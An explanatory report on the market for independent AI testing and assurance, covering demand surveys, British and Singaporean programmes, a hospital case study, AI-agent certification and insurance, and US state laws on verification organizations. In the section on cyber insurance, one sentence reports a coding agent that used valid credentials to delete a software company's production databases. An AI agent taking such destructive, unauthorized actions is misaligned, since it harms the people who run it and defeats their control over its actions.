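Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with 145 partner organizations from industry, universities and civil society, published a series of reports on this market in 2026. According to Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, companies hire outside testers when regulation, legal liability or the market pushes them to. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, gives four reasons why few do: unclear rules, little awareness of what outside testing offers, little knowledge of newer risks, and fear of exposing trade secrets. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, cites a fifth reason from the same research, that model developers already have their own testing teams. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance, and an Armilla colleague attended the workshop behind the report.

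A furniture shop with a customer-service chatbot could meet all five obstacles. Its managers may not know that the chatbot can promise refunds the shop doesn't owe, or that there are firms that would check. If they find such a firm, their lawyer may be unable to say whether any rule requires the test. The chatbot's supplier may refuse to show its instructions to an outside tester, and may add that it has already tested the product.

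Partnership on AI also reports that 52% of respondents at a March 2026 workshop in Glasgow, which it hosted with Britain's National Physical Laboratory, saw low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. Pratt gives neither the exact question nor the number of answers. Another question at the workshop, about remedies, drew 76 answers, and if as many people answered this one, the 52% would be about 40 people. On remedies, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, such as public registers of AI uses. Most of the audience worked on assurance, so the poll shows that the trade thinks it has too few customers, but it doesn't explain why potential customers aren't buying.

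For *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by Britain's science ministry, DSIT, the contractor DG Cities surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries as possible buyers of AI testing. Almost all were familiar with general methods such as risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but fewer were familiar with methods specific to AI, such as bias audits (62%) and red teaming (35%). Only 44% felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British rules.

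Other surveys come from firms with something to sell. In early 2026, the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton surveyed nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders, according to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* (2026). Of those surveyed, 78% lacked full confidence that their organization could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. A company that expects to fail may hire a testing firm to help, or it may avoid an audit whose result could end up in court.

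Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that 67% of business leaders would trust AI tools more if an outside organization had validated them. BSI, the British standards body, cited this figure when it launched three such validation services in October 2026. Leaders who agree with that statement may still be unwilling to pay for the validation.

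Demand is stronger where mistakes have serious consequences. In defense and security, the risk of grave errors and the need to check suppliers' claims create demand for AI assurance in general, according to Imperial College London. Buyers turn to outside testers because government organizations lack skills and resources, or because they want an independent test or a lower price. Even there, testing firms lack long-term funding.

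Many companies that pay for a test may pay only once. Testing firms said at the Glasgow event that most of their work comes before a system's launch, and that customers request monitoring afterwards less than any other service. A testing firm with one-off customers has no dependable income to keep its tests up to date.

### Britain's estimate of the market

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government valued the country's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, with 524 firms. It forecast more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to widespread use of AI. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, produced the 2024 figures for DSIT. The £1.01 billion is gross value added, roughly the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy in, not the amount customers spent on tests.

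Only 84 of the 524 firms specialize in AI assurance. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 firms with several lines of business and 33 companies that DSIT calls in-house adopters. Together they account for about £650 million of the total, though that figure depends heavily on how much of their work counts as assurance. The specialists account for £360 million, an average of £4.3 million each, but most are small, so a few larger firms probably bring in much of the £360 million. Elsewhere, the roadmap gives a count of 161 UK-based assurance firms and does not explain why it differs from 524.

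The forecasts are more speculative. In 2024, DSIT calculated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had for five years, even with many barriers still in place. This would require growth of about 18.5% a year. The later forecast of £18.8 billion would require about 30.5% a year for 11 years, and the government published it in the roadmap without showing how it was calculated.

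DSIT also estimated that the gap between firms' sales and what customers might spend was £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion.

### Certifying people before firms

The roadmap lists four barriers to the growth of outside testing: uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information about AI systems, and too little innovation. Most of these are problems for the firms that sell tests. Only the access problem, in the form of customers' fear of sharing secrets, also appears among Pratt's reasons for low demand, although Partnership on AI expects better testing firms to attract more customers. In 2024, DSIT had separately promised a website and a toolkit for small businesses to raise awareness.

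The government cites a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A metric can cause harm by falsely reassuring people, as New York's impact ratio can when it hides bias among the top scores. The 38% is not a failure rate for the 524 firms, because "governance tools" is a broad term and the roadmap doesn't give the number of tools reviewed. Still, the finding suggests that a buyer who picks a tool at random runs a serious risk of picking a bad one.

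To help buyers choose, the government considered certifying individual testers, certifying processes such as bias audits, or accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with individuals. Certifying a process can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms in a 2021 survey had opted out because of the cost. Accrediting firms requires standards to judge them by, and few exist for such a varied set of services.

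That reasoning is sound, but a certificate for individuals has limited value to a buyer such as a hospital, because it would show only that the tester had the right training, and a well-trained tester can still use an invalid test. Accreditation without proper standards would have been worse, because buyers would have taken it as proof of quality.

Britain has been slow to build a profession of AI testers. A consortium to do so launched in June 2026 in partnership with BCS, the professional body for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). Its first-year tasks are to write a code of ethics, a description of the skills testers need and a list of the information they need from customers. A certificate would come after that, so buyers are unlikely to see one before the second half of 2027.

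ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025) reports that UKAS, Britain's accreditation service, has accredited BSI to certify companies' AI management systems. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI but doesn't show that a particular chatbot gives correct answers, which one of BSI's new services covers.

### The £11 million fund

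The government announced the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in the roadmap. The fund equals about 1.1% of the estimated market in 2024, or £131,000 for each of the 84 specialists. It will pay for research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods, with a focus on highly capable AI, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). Like Innovate UK's benchmarking competition, it supports tools before they have customers.

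DSIT planned to open the first round in spring 2026. The OECD's entry, last updated on July 28, still described the spending in the future tense and listed no open call or winner. DSIT doesn't appear to have announced either since.

The fund might support projects like those in DSIT's smaller Fairness Innovation Challenge, which awarded over £500,000 to four teams that developed ways to audit AI for bias in healthcare, hiring, finance and universities. The challenge ended in March 2025, and its results are public. At about £125,000 a team, £11 million would support about 88 such projects. Each would then need someone to maintain it, and British grants tend to exclude that work. For example, the UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, which also covers AI assurance, won't pay for ongoing operating costs.

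The government could instead use the money to help companies buy tests. If a test cost £10,000 and the fund paid half, the fund could subsidize 2,200 tests. Some buyers would have paid the full price anyway and others would stop when the subsidy ended, but testing firms would learn which customers bought again.

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, partly does this through AI Live Testing. Financial firms apply to the regulator, and its staff and Advai, a testing company, help them evaluate their AI. Testing for the latest group of firms was due to start in April 2026. The firms don't have to find a tester or guess what the regulator thinks of their methods, which removes two of the obstacles on Pratt's list. But if the FCA pays for the help, the scheme can't show what firms would pay for it themselves.

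### Singapore's matchmaking

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation (2025), a nonprofit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot from February to May 2025. The pilot brought together 17 organizations that had built or deployed AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms, and about half of the 33 were based in Singapore. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, including the company's own data and instructions.

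Each deployer chose the risks that worried it most. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered. Standard Chartered, a bank, checked whether AI-written emails to wealthy clients contradicted the facts. A recruitment company, MIND Interview, measured the same impact ratios that New York requires, although no New York rule applied to the pilot.

Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of combined work by both sides, spread over two to four weeks. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, that work would cost $5,000 to $10,000. The most common difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17 pairs, was finding or creating suitable test data. Ready-made benchmarks were of little use except for checking offensive content, because no public benchmark contains questions about a particular bank's internal rules. Only five pairs reported trouble with confidentiality,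 privacy or security, though the companies most worried about secrecy had presumably not volunteered.

Most testers used a few hundred test cases, which can easily miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000, a test of 300 questions has a 3% chance of catching it. Catching such a fault with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 questions, not the roughly 10,000 that the co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI gave in the foundation's report. A test of 10,000 questions would miss the fault 37% of the time. Thorough testing therefore costs much more than the pilot's modest hours suggest.

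The foundation turned the pilot into a permanent program, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. It introduces deployers to testers for free, and they agree on commercial terms themselves. They have three months to complete the test and must publish a case study, but the results stay private. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the foundation was working towards paying part of the tester's fee, with testing in Singapore as one condition. The foundation's current web page, also titled *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, still leaves the choice of partner to "commercial discussions".

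The 2025 rules also required each application to add something new to the foundation's knowledge, such as a kind of AI or an industry that the pilot had not covered. This suits a program meant for learning, but it favors first tests over repeat tests. A bank that wanted to retest last year's chatbot after an update might not have qualified.

### One pairing: a hospital and a software company

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, uses a language model to summarize reports of colonoscopies and of the tissue samples taken during them. The summary recommends when the patient should come back, following US medical guidelines. A mistake could leave a patient at high risk of cancer waiting years too long for the next examination.

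A free evaluation tool already scored the hospital's summaries automatically, but the hospital didn't know whether the scores agreed with doctors' judgment. If they did, the hospital could use the application widely without having a person check every summary. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes the more detailed test that the hospital and SoftServe, a software consultancy, built for the pilot.

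The hospital supplied about 100 old reports with patients' identities removed, and medical experts recorded the correct facts and recommendation for each. In its two main checks, SoftServe compared eight facts in the AI's summary, such as the number of polyps and the size of the largest, and the AI's recommendation with the experts' answers. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as ordinary computer code, so it could see which recommendation followed from a given set of facts without asking another language model to judge.

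The scores are confidential, but SoftServe and the hospital published some lessons. The AI sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Suppose the guidelines call for an early return if a patient has at least five polyps or any polyp of 10 millimeters or more. A patient with six polyps, one of them 12 millimeters wide, should return early on both grounds. An AI that counted only three polyps would still give the right advice, and a test of the advice alone would miss the error. If the next patient had six small polyps, the same error would delay the examination.

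The hospital's application extracted all eight facts at once. SoftServe also found that extracting them one at a time was significantly more accurate, which the hospital could use to improve the application. The test also revealed that SoftServe's own testing code had left out some unusual cases in the guidelines.

One weakness is that the tested version differed slightly from the one the doctors used, because the hospital changed the application's instructions so that it would list the eight facts in a form the test could read. The sample was also small. Even if the AI had made no errors in 100 reports, its true error rate could have been as high as 3%. SoftServe and the hospital suggested that 1,000 examples might be necessary.

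The test took about 30 hours of the two teams' time, and the cost of running the models was minimal. The case study doesn't mention a fee. The AI Verify Foundation later told sandbox applicants that testers might want paid work, particularly if they had already done a free test, so some of the pilot's testers apparently worked unpaid, and SoftServe may have been one of them. Public money paid for the introduction, and the hospital contributed its experts' time.

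The case study doesn't mention an agreement to continue, and it describes two obstacles. The hospital runs its application on PAIR, a government platform that can't run SoftServe's code automatically, so someone would have to connect the two or staff would have to take extra steps for each report. Experts would also have to label new reports to check each change to the application. At ten minutes a report, labeling 1,000 reports would take 167 hours, more than five times the effort of the whole pilot test.

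### Why a tailored test is hard to sell twice

SoftServe's eight facts and its code for the guidelines are useful to other hospitals that summarize colonoscopies, but to hardly anyone else. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, by Partnership on AI and Resaro, describes the same difficulty in three jobs done by Resaro, a testing firm that took part in the pilot.

In the first job, the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg wanted to launch a chatbot that answered citizens' questions about crime statistics, a few weeks before a state election in 2026. Resaro graded it from A to E on 12 qualities, including factual accuracy, handling of misspelled questions and resistance to manipulation. The minister used the grades to decide whether to launch it, and ministry staff looked up individual failures to judge how serious they were.

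A legal research service hired Resaro to test a tool that answers lawyers' questions from case law. The tool's answers mostly matched the documents it found, but it often missed the most relevant ones, so a lawyer could get an accurate summary of the wrong cases. Resaro could find this problem only by checking the search and the answer separately against the relevant country's law.

For a healthcare provider, Resaro compared a practicing radiologist with software that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays. The provider also had to decide how sensitive the software should be, since a more sensitive setting misses fewer diseases but sends more healthy patients for review.

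Resaro could use some of the same work, such as the spelling and manipulation tests, for both the crime chatbot and the legal tool, but not the same correct answers. Almost nothing from either job would help with X-rays.

This makes the business hard to expand. Suppose a tailored test takes a firm 75 hours, which costs $7,500 at $100 an hour, and the firm charges $10,000. Each job leaves $2,500, so the firm needs 80 jobs a year to pay one $200,000 engineer to maintain its software. The Singapore pilot had 17 deployers. If half the work carried over from one job to the next, the firm would need 32 jobs. If it instead charged $20,000, it would need 16, but small companies would drop out. Promptfoo avoids this problem because its customers write their own questions and all use the same attack generators.

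Testers can be tempted to sell a generic test as a tailored one, and most buyers can't tell the difference. In The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), Alex Leung, a co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, said that many testers may simply run public benchmarks or standard attack messages against a client's system. Leung called this a useful start but not enough.

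Resaro's approach is to build each test from reusable quality measures, about 15 for a typical application. It is preparing the method for adoption as a European standard, which would benefit the company because it sells the software that runs the method. Reusing measures looks most promising where many buyers need nearly the same test. Resaro's X-ray project, for example, laid the groundwork for a test that other health systems could use when choosing radiology software.

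### What the programs show about demand

Singapore has also moved to accredit testing firms, a step that Britain judged premature. The AI Verify Foundation announced the plan in May 2026, and its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* presents the scheme as already running. The foundation charges firms no fees. It assesses their technical skill against IMDA's guide to testing applications built on language models, and checks that they are financially sustainable.

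Singapore could move faster partly because its scheme is narrower. It covers technical testing of AI systems, with a published guide to five common risks, while Britain was considering a wider range of services, from staff training to audits of a company's management. Accreditation should help buyers who already want a test avoid the worst testing firms, but it won't do much for companies that don't know they need one.

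The pilot showed that companies will have their AI tested when someone else finds the tester, the results stay private and they may not have to pay. Interest outlasted the pilot, and the foundation had signed up the first members of its next group by the time it reported the results. Later projects included AI for healthcare, recruitment and services involving minors, according to Galvez (2026), in *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance*. But nine of the original 17 applications were already in full use and seven in limited use, so most of the deployers had launched before this test.

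The foundation could find out more cheaply. If it begins paying part of the fees, it could pay a quarter of the price for some deployers and three quarters for others, then ask all of them a year later whether they had bought another test without help. The number of pilot deployers that have since paid for a second test would also help, but neither the foundation nor the testers appear to have published it.

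Britain has even less evidence about paying customers, because its figures describe the firms that sell assurance. Its fund would produce more tools for those firms to sell. If low demand is the main problem, as the Glasgow audience thought, the fund could produce more prototypes that nobody buys.

Governments could also become customers. Partnership on AI recommends including independent assurance in public purchasing rules, and Wahl suggests making it an advantage in bidding at first and a requirement as the market matures. Baden-Württemberg's ministry commissioned a test without such a rule because it was about to launch a chatbot on a sensitive subject just before an election. A purchasing rule would extend testing to less prominent systems, and suppliers would probably add the cost to their prices. But if the rule required only a report from an outside tester, suppliers would have good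 reason to buy the cheapest report.

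## Insurance that depends on an AI audit

An insurer that relied on a worthless test report would pay for it later in claims, unlike a supplier bidding for a public contract. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that because insurers bear this loss, while testing firms lose little when their reports are wrong, insurers will both create demand for AI testing and improve its quality. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI certification and insurance, so the company would profit if the argument were widely accepted.

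### How a premium could pay for a test

An insurer bases a premium on the chance of a claim and its likely size. If it can't tell careful companies from careless ones, it has to charge them all the same premium, so the careful ones pay too much. A test that separates the two groups lets the insurer charge careful companies less, and the saving may cover the cost of the test.

Suppose an insurer covers companies' AI agents for claims of up to $1 million. Half the companies are careful and have a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The other half are careless and have a 6% chance. The average company costs the insurer $40,000 a year in claims, so the insurer adds 50% for its own costs and profit and charges everyone $60,000. A company that could prove it was careful would pay $30,000. If the test to prove it costs $20,000, the company still saves $10,000.

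In general, let $L$ be the amount of cover, $\bar{p}$ the average chance of a claim, $p$ the careful company's chance, $m$ the insurer's markup (here 1.5) and $T$ the price of the test. The test pays for itself when

$$m(\bar{p} - p)L > T.$$

With these numbers, $L$ has to exceed about $667,000. A shop that wanted only $250,000 of cover would save $7,500 and skip the test.

If every company took the test and 30% of the careless ones passed, the insurer would have to charge certified companies about $43,800. A careful company would then save only $16,200, which is less than the test costs. An insurer therefore has a reason to care about validation, which few other buyers of AI tests pay for.

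A good test could also spread without a rule requiring it. Once the careful companies had passed the test and moved to the lower price, the insurer would have to charge the rest $90,000, so a careful company that skipped the test would pay as much as a careless one.

Insurers have paid for testing before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment. Its mark became a test of whether a product was insurable, and legislators later wrote it into law.

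Companies say they want AI cover, but they may not want it enough to pay for much testing. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated generative AI cover. Ten percent of a $60,000 premium is $6,000, well below the price of the test.

### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). It had raised another $40 million by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). Its founders include Rune Kvist, who used to work at Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, who was METR's chief operating officer.

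AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, has 51 requirements on subjects such as data leaks, invented answers and unauthorized actions. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes how a company gets certified. AIUC reviews the company's agent, policies and safeguards, and helps it fix the gaps. AIUC then tests the agent with hostile messages and other difficult situations before an outside auditor examines the evidence. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC approved as an auditor. BSI now offers the service too, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

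The first certificate usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor repeats the full audit every year, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company whose agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that AI helps run and analyze the tests, while people make the final check.

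These tests are close to routine use because the certificate requires them on a regular schedule. But makers can update their agents between tests. A company that switched its agent to a new model a week after a quarterly test could run an untested version for nearly three months.

### Who has bought it

In February 2026, ElevenLabs became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). The policy covers agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, for example when an agent gives someone incorrect information. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIUC's cover goes up to $50 million. AIUC doesn't appear to have published its premiums or the discount for a good test result, so outsiders can't check whether the saving covers the cost of the tests.

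Other certified companies include the automation firm UiPath, the customer-service company Intercom and Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website. Only ElevenLabs seems to have announced a policy. The others may have unpublicized insurance, but a certificate is useful without insurance. Companies that pass get a badge for their sales material. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser considers requests from buyers the clearest reason to get certified. If so, the money for testing comes from sales budgets, as some of Vals AI's revenue probably does, and the insurance mainly makes the badge more convincing.

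AIUC-1 reduces the setup work that troubles firms selling tailored tests. Companies that build agents on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. Immobiliare.it certified its property-inquiry agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. That is little enough work to repeat every quarter, but it leaves little time to write tests about Immobiliare.it's own listings. An agent could resist every attack and still give a caller the wrong number of bedrooms.

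### The tester who also sells the insurance

Zeltser mainly objects that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. It also approves the auditors. The customer chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to certify, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies before 2008. AIUC also helps customers fix gaps, which adds to the problem because it then judges agents it advised on.

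AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business keeps them honest, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the AI agents it certifies. This is a better safeguard than a bias auditor in New York has, but AIUC may have less at stake than its founders suggest. Leung and colleagues class it as a managing general agent, a firm that arranges policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers normally pay most of the claims, while the firm risks its commission and its relationship with them. Claims may also arrive years after AIUC collects its certification fees. The insurers behind AIUC have the most to lose from a lenient test, so it would be safer if they chose the tester.

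### Armilla's liability cover

Armilla has sold AI liability cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London since April 2025. It raised its coverage limit to $25 million in January 2026, according to Leung and colleagues. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests a customer's models for weaknesses before agreeing to cover them, and checks the customer's risk management against international standards.

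Armilla uses the test to help decide whether to sell a policy, so the customer can't pick a lenient auditor, although it can go to another insurer. AIUC's certificate is more useful to outsiders, because a hospital choosing a voice agent, for example, can ask to see the audit report. Armilla's warranties partly serve the same purpose. A company selling invoice-reading software could use one to back its promise of a certain accuracy.

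Armilla won't cover anything related to medical diagnostics, or applications focused on mental health, so the colonoscopy summaries at the hospital in Singapore might be hard to insure with it, however well they did in tests. These exclusions are sensible for a small insurer, but the insurance market may then bring no money for testing where errors do the most harm.

Leung and colleagues reviewed 14 insurance products that cover AI and linked only AIUC's to a named audit. They worked from insurers' public descriptions, which can differ from the contracts. In January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will start selling a policy for small US companies that use AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. On the invented numbers above, small policies like this one couldn't pay for a $20,000 test, so their insurers will probably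 have to rely on questionnaires or automated checks.

### Free cover and new exclusions

In the invented example, an untested company paid $60,000 for AI cover. Many real companies pay nothing extra, because their ordinary policies neither include nor exclude AI. If a company's hiring software discriminates against older applicants, its policy for employment claims may well pay. Insurers call this silent cover, and it accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to the broker Aon in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Companies with silent cover can't save money by taking a test, because they already pay nothing extra for AI cover.

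Insurers have begun to withdraw free cover for AI risks. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, published optional clauses that exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, it applies to any claim arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone.

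It isn't clear how widely insurers will apply these exclusions. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. In October, Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so its opposition is unsurprising, but it has enough customers to make insurers hesitate.

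Cyber insurers, by contrast, are adding AI to their policies, often with low limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a company with $5 million of cover that might get only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for losses caused by intruders. In April 2026, a coding agent using valid credentials deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company. Nobody had broken in, so such a policy might not have paid.

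Exclusions could help testing firms by giving companies a reason to buy specialist cover. But a company can instead change insurers, as Marsh advises, or go without cover. An insurer that excludes AI also no longer has a reason to care whether its customers' agents work.

### Pricing without loss records

AI insurers have few past claims to use in setting prices, and those claims soon go out of date, whereas car insurers can draw on millions of past accidents. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. They propose using test scores in place of some of the missing claims data, much as cyber insurers can use the results of simulated break-ins.

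Somebody still has to show that agents with better scores cause fewer claims. In the invented example, an insurer with 100 careful and 100 careless customers would expect two claims a year from the careful group and six from the careless group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After five years the difference would be convincing, but by then the customers would be using different agents.

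Insurers could learn faster by pooling their claims data. In the Closed Claims Project, data from malpractice claims helped anesthesiologists develop safer methods, which also lowered their premiums. An insurer may not want to share its data with rivals, though Trout and colleagues argue that AI data will soon lose its value anyway. They acknowledge that the industry has to coordinate to build a shared database, because it is a public good, like the benchmarks insurers would use.

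Test results can also be used against the company that paid for them. David Sacks, now on a White House AI task force, pointed out that an insurer could sometimes use a safety problem reported internally to deny cover to a company's directors. He saw this as a way to strengthen the industry's voluntary safety agreement, but it could also lead a cautious lawyer to advise the company to test less. Insurers could prevent this by promising not to penalize customers who find a fault and fix it promptly.

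### Harms too small or too large to insure

Partnership on AI points out that AI insurance will mainly cover legal liability. An insurer gains from a test only if the test prevents claims. A family that loses food aid because of a chatbot's bad advice is unlikely to sue, and a job applicant may never learn that software rejected her. Insurers have little reason to pay for tests that would protect either of them.

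Other losses are hard to insure because they are too large or reach too many customers at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents for $1 million each and expects 20 full claims a year, or $20 million. If 300 of the agents use the same model and a faulty update causes a full claim on each, the insurer owes $300 million. Testing each agent before the update wouldn't have revealed the fault.

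Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a co-author of the AIUC report, has said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company but couldn't price thousands of simultaneous claims. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the risk of simultaneous claims across many insurers' customers. Some insurers exclude such events from coverage, so they no longer have that reason to pay for tests that might prevent them.

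Insurers also have little power over the frontier developers. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re, one of the largest insurers in this market, offers up to $50 million in cover. A developer facing claims in the billions would lose little by failing the test for a policy of that size.

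For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest government guarantees and a mutual insurer that the developers would jointly own, as nuclear power companies do. Members would have a strong reason to inspect one another because they would share the losses. But developers could refuse to join unless a law or their customers required them to have insurance.

The report warns of a disaster with $100 billion in direct damage. Some people in the insurance industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The report has co-authors from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, but they did not all endorse every claim. Several co-authors work for AVERI, an auditing institute that AIUC helps fund, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches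 institute for independent AI safety audits*.

### Tests before insurance

Partnership on AI expects insurance to increase demand for outside testing eventually, but thinks the testing sector has to develop first. Wahl, of Armilla, agrees that the methods for measuring AI risk are still maturing. Trout and colleagues are more optimistic, and think insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates. However, they describe a cold-start problem in which standards, claims data and cover all depend on one another.

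So far, AIUC's history supports Partnership on AI's view. Venture investors financed the company, and the companies seeking certificates presumably pay for the audits. Insurers have covered agents that passed, but there is no public sign that they paid to develop the tests. By contrast, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories. There would be much better evidence that premiums can pay for routine testing if a large insurer that sold no tests published a lower price for customers who passed one.

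## Independent verification laws and proposals to fund them by fees

A legislature can require every company to have its AI tested, while an insurer can ask for a test only from companies that want a policy. Four US states passed laws in 2026 on outside checks of AI. Most of these laws concern independent verification organizations (IVOs), which a government designates or licenses to check AI systems against set criteria. Only the Illinois law requires anyone to buy an outside check.

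### California's list of suppliers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on September 9, 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and designate the organizations that meet them. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as a misleading audit report, a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

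The law doesn't require any company to hire an IVO. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. A developer can therefore choose its IVO, negotiate the fee and hire a different one the next year, so an IVO can still hope that a good report will bring repeat business.

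From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone in California from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the agency. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

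These rules are sensible, but they add to auditors' costs without bringing them any customers. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, a three-person firm that spent 100 hours writing the required procedures and registering would spend $10,000, or $5,000 per audit if it sold two in its first year. Auditors will also pay an annual registration fee, according to CalMatters, which tracks the state's bills. Licensed accounting firms have an advantage, because the law treats them as already meeting some of its requirements on independence and reporting.

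Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom moved up the deadlines for both projects. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets a deadline of May 1, 2027 for the IVO criteria, eight months earlier than the law requires, and December 1, 2027 for the registry.

### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 gives companies one reason to buy an audit. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer could show the audit to a jury as evidence that it had been careful.

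An early draft of the bill offered much more, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a state-approved body had certified the system, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance each year of a $10 million lawsuit and a 50% chance of losing it, for an expected loss of $250,000 a year. If the presumption cut the chance of losing to 20%, the certificate would save the developer an expected $150,000 a year. An audit that merely counted as evidence and cut the chance to 45% would save $25,000, which might not cover the price of the audit.

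Removing the presumption weakened demand for audits, but it probably also prevented some bad audits. The more a certificate is worth in court, the more a company gains by finding a lenient certifier, and an injured customer would bear the loss. The same draft would have had the certifying bodies write the requirements they certified against.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source. Fathom's *The Missing Layer* describes the same irregular demand that testing firms reported in Glasgow. A voluntary list of approved suppliers might make buying easier, but it doesn't make anyone buy regularly.

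Connecticut's HB 5222, enacted in May 2026, set up a similar pilot. The state can choose up to five IVOs, which will assess AI systems that their owners volunteer. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies whose systems pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If Connecticut publishes the number of buyers and the fees, the pilot could show how much companies will pay for legal protection.

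### Illinois and the federal bills

Illinois is the exception. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of their catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the companies, and that the law doesn't specify who approves them.

Who pays depends on how Illinois interprets "financially independent." In accounting, an auditor can count as independent even though the client pays its fee. If Illinois accepts that meaning, developers will presumably choose and pay their auditors. If it rules out fees from developers, someone else will have to pay. METR would qualify under either reading because it refuses companies' money, but its donors would then be paying for developers' legal compliance.

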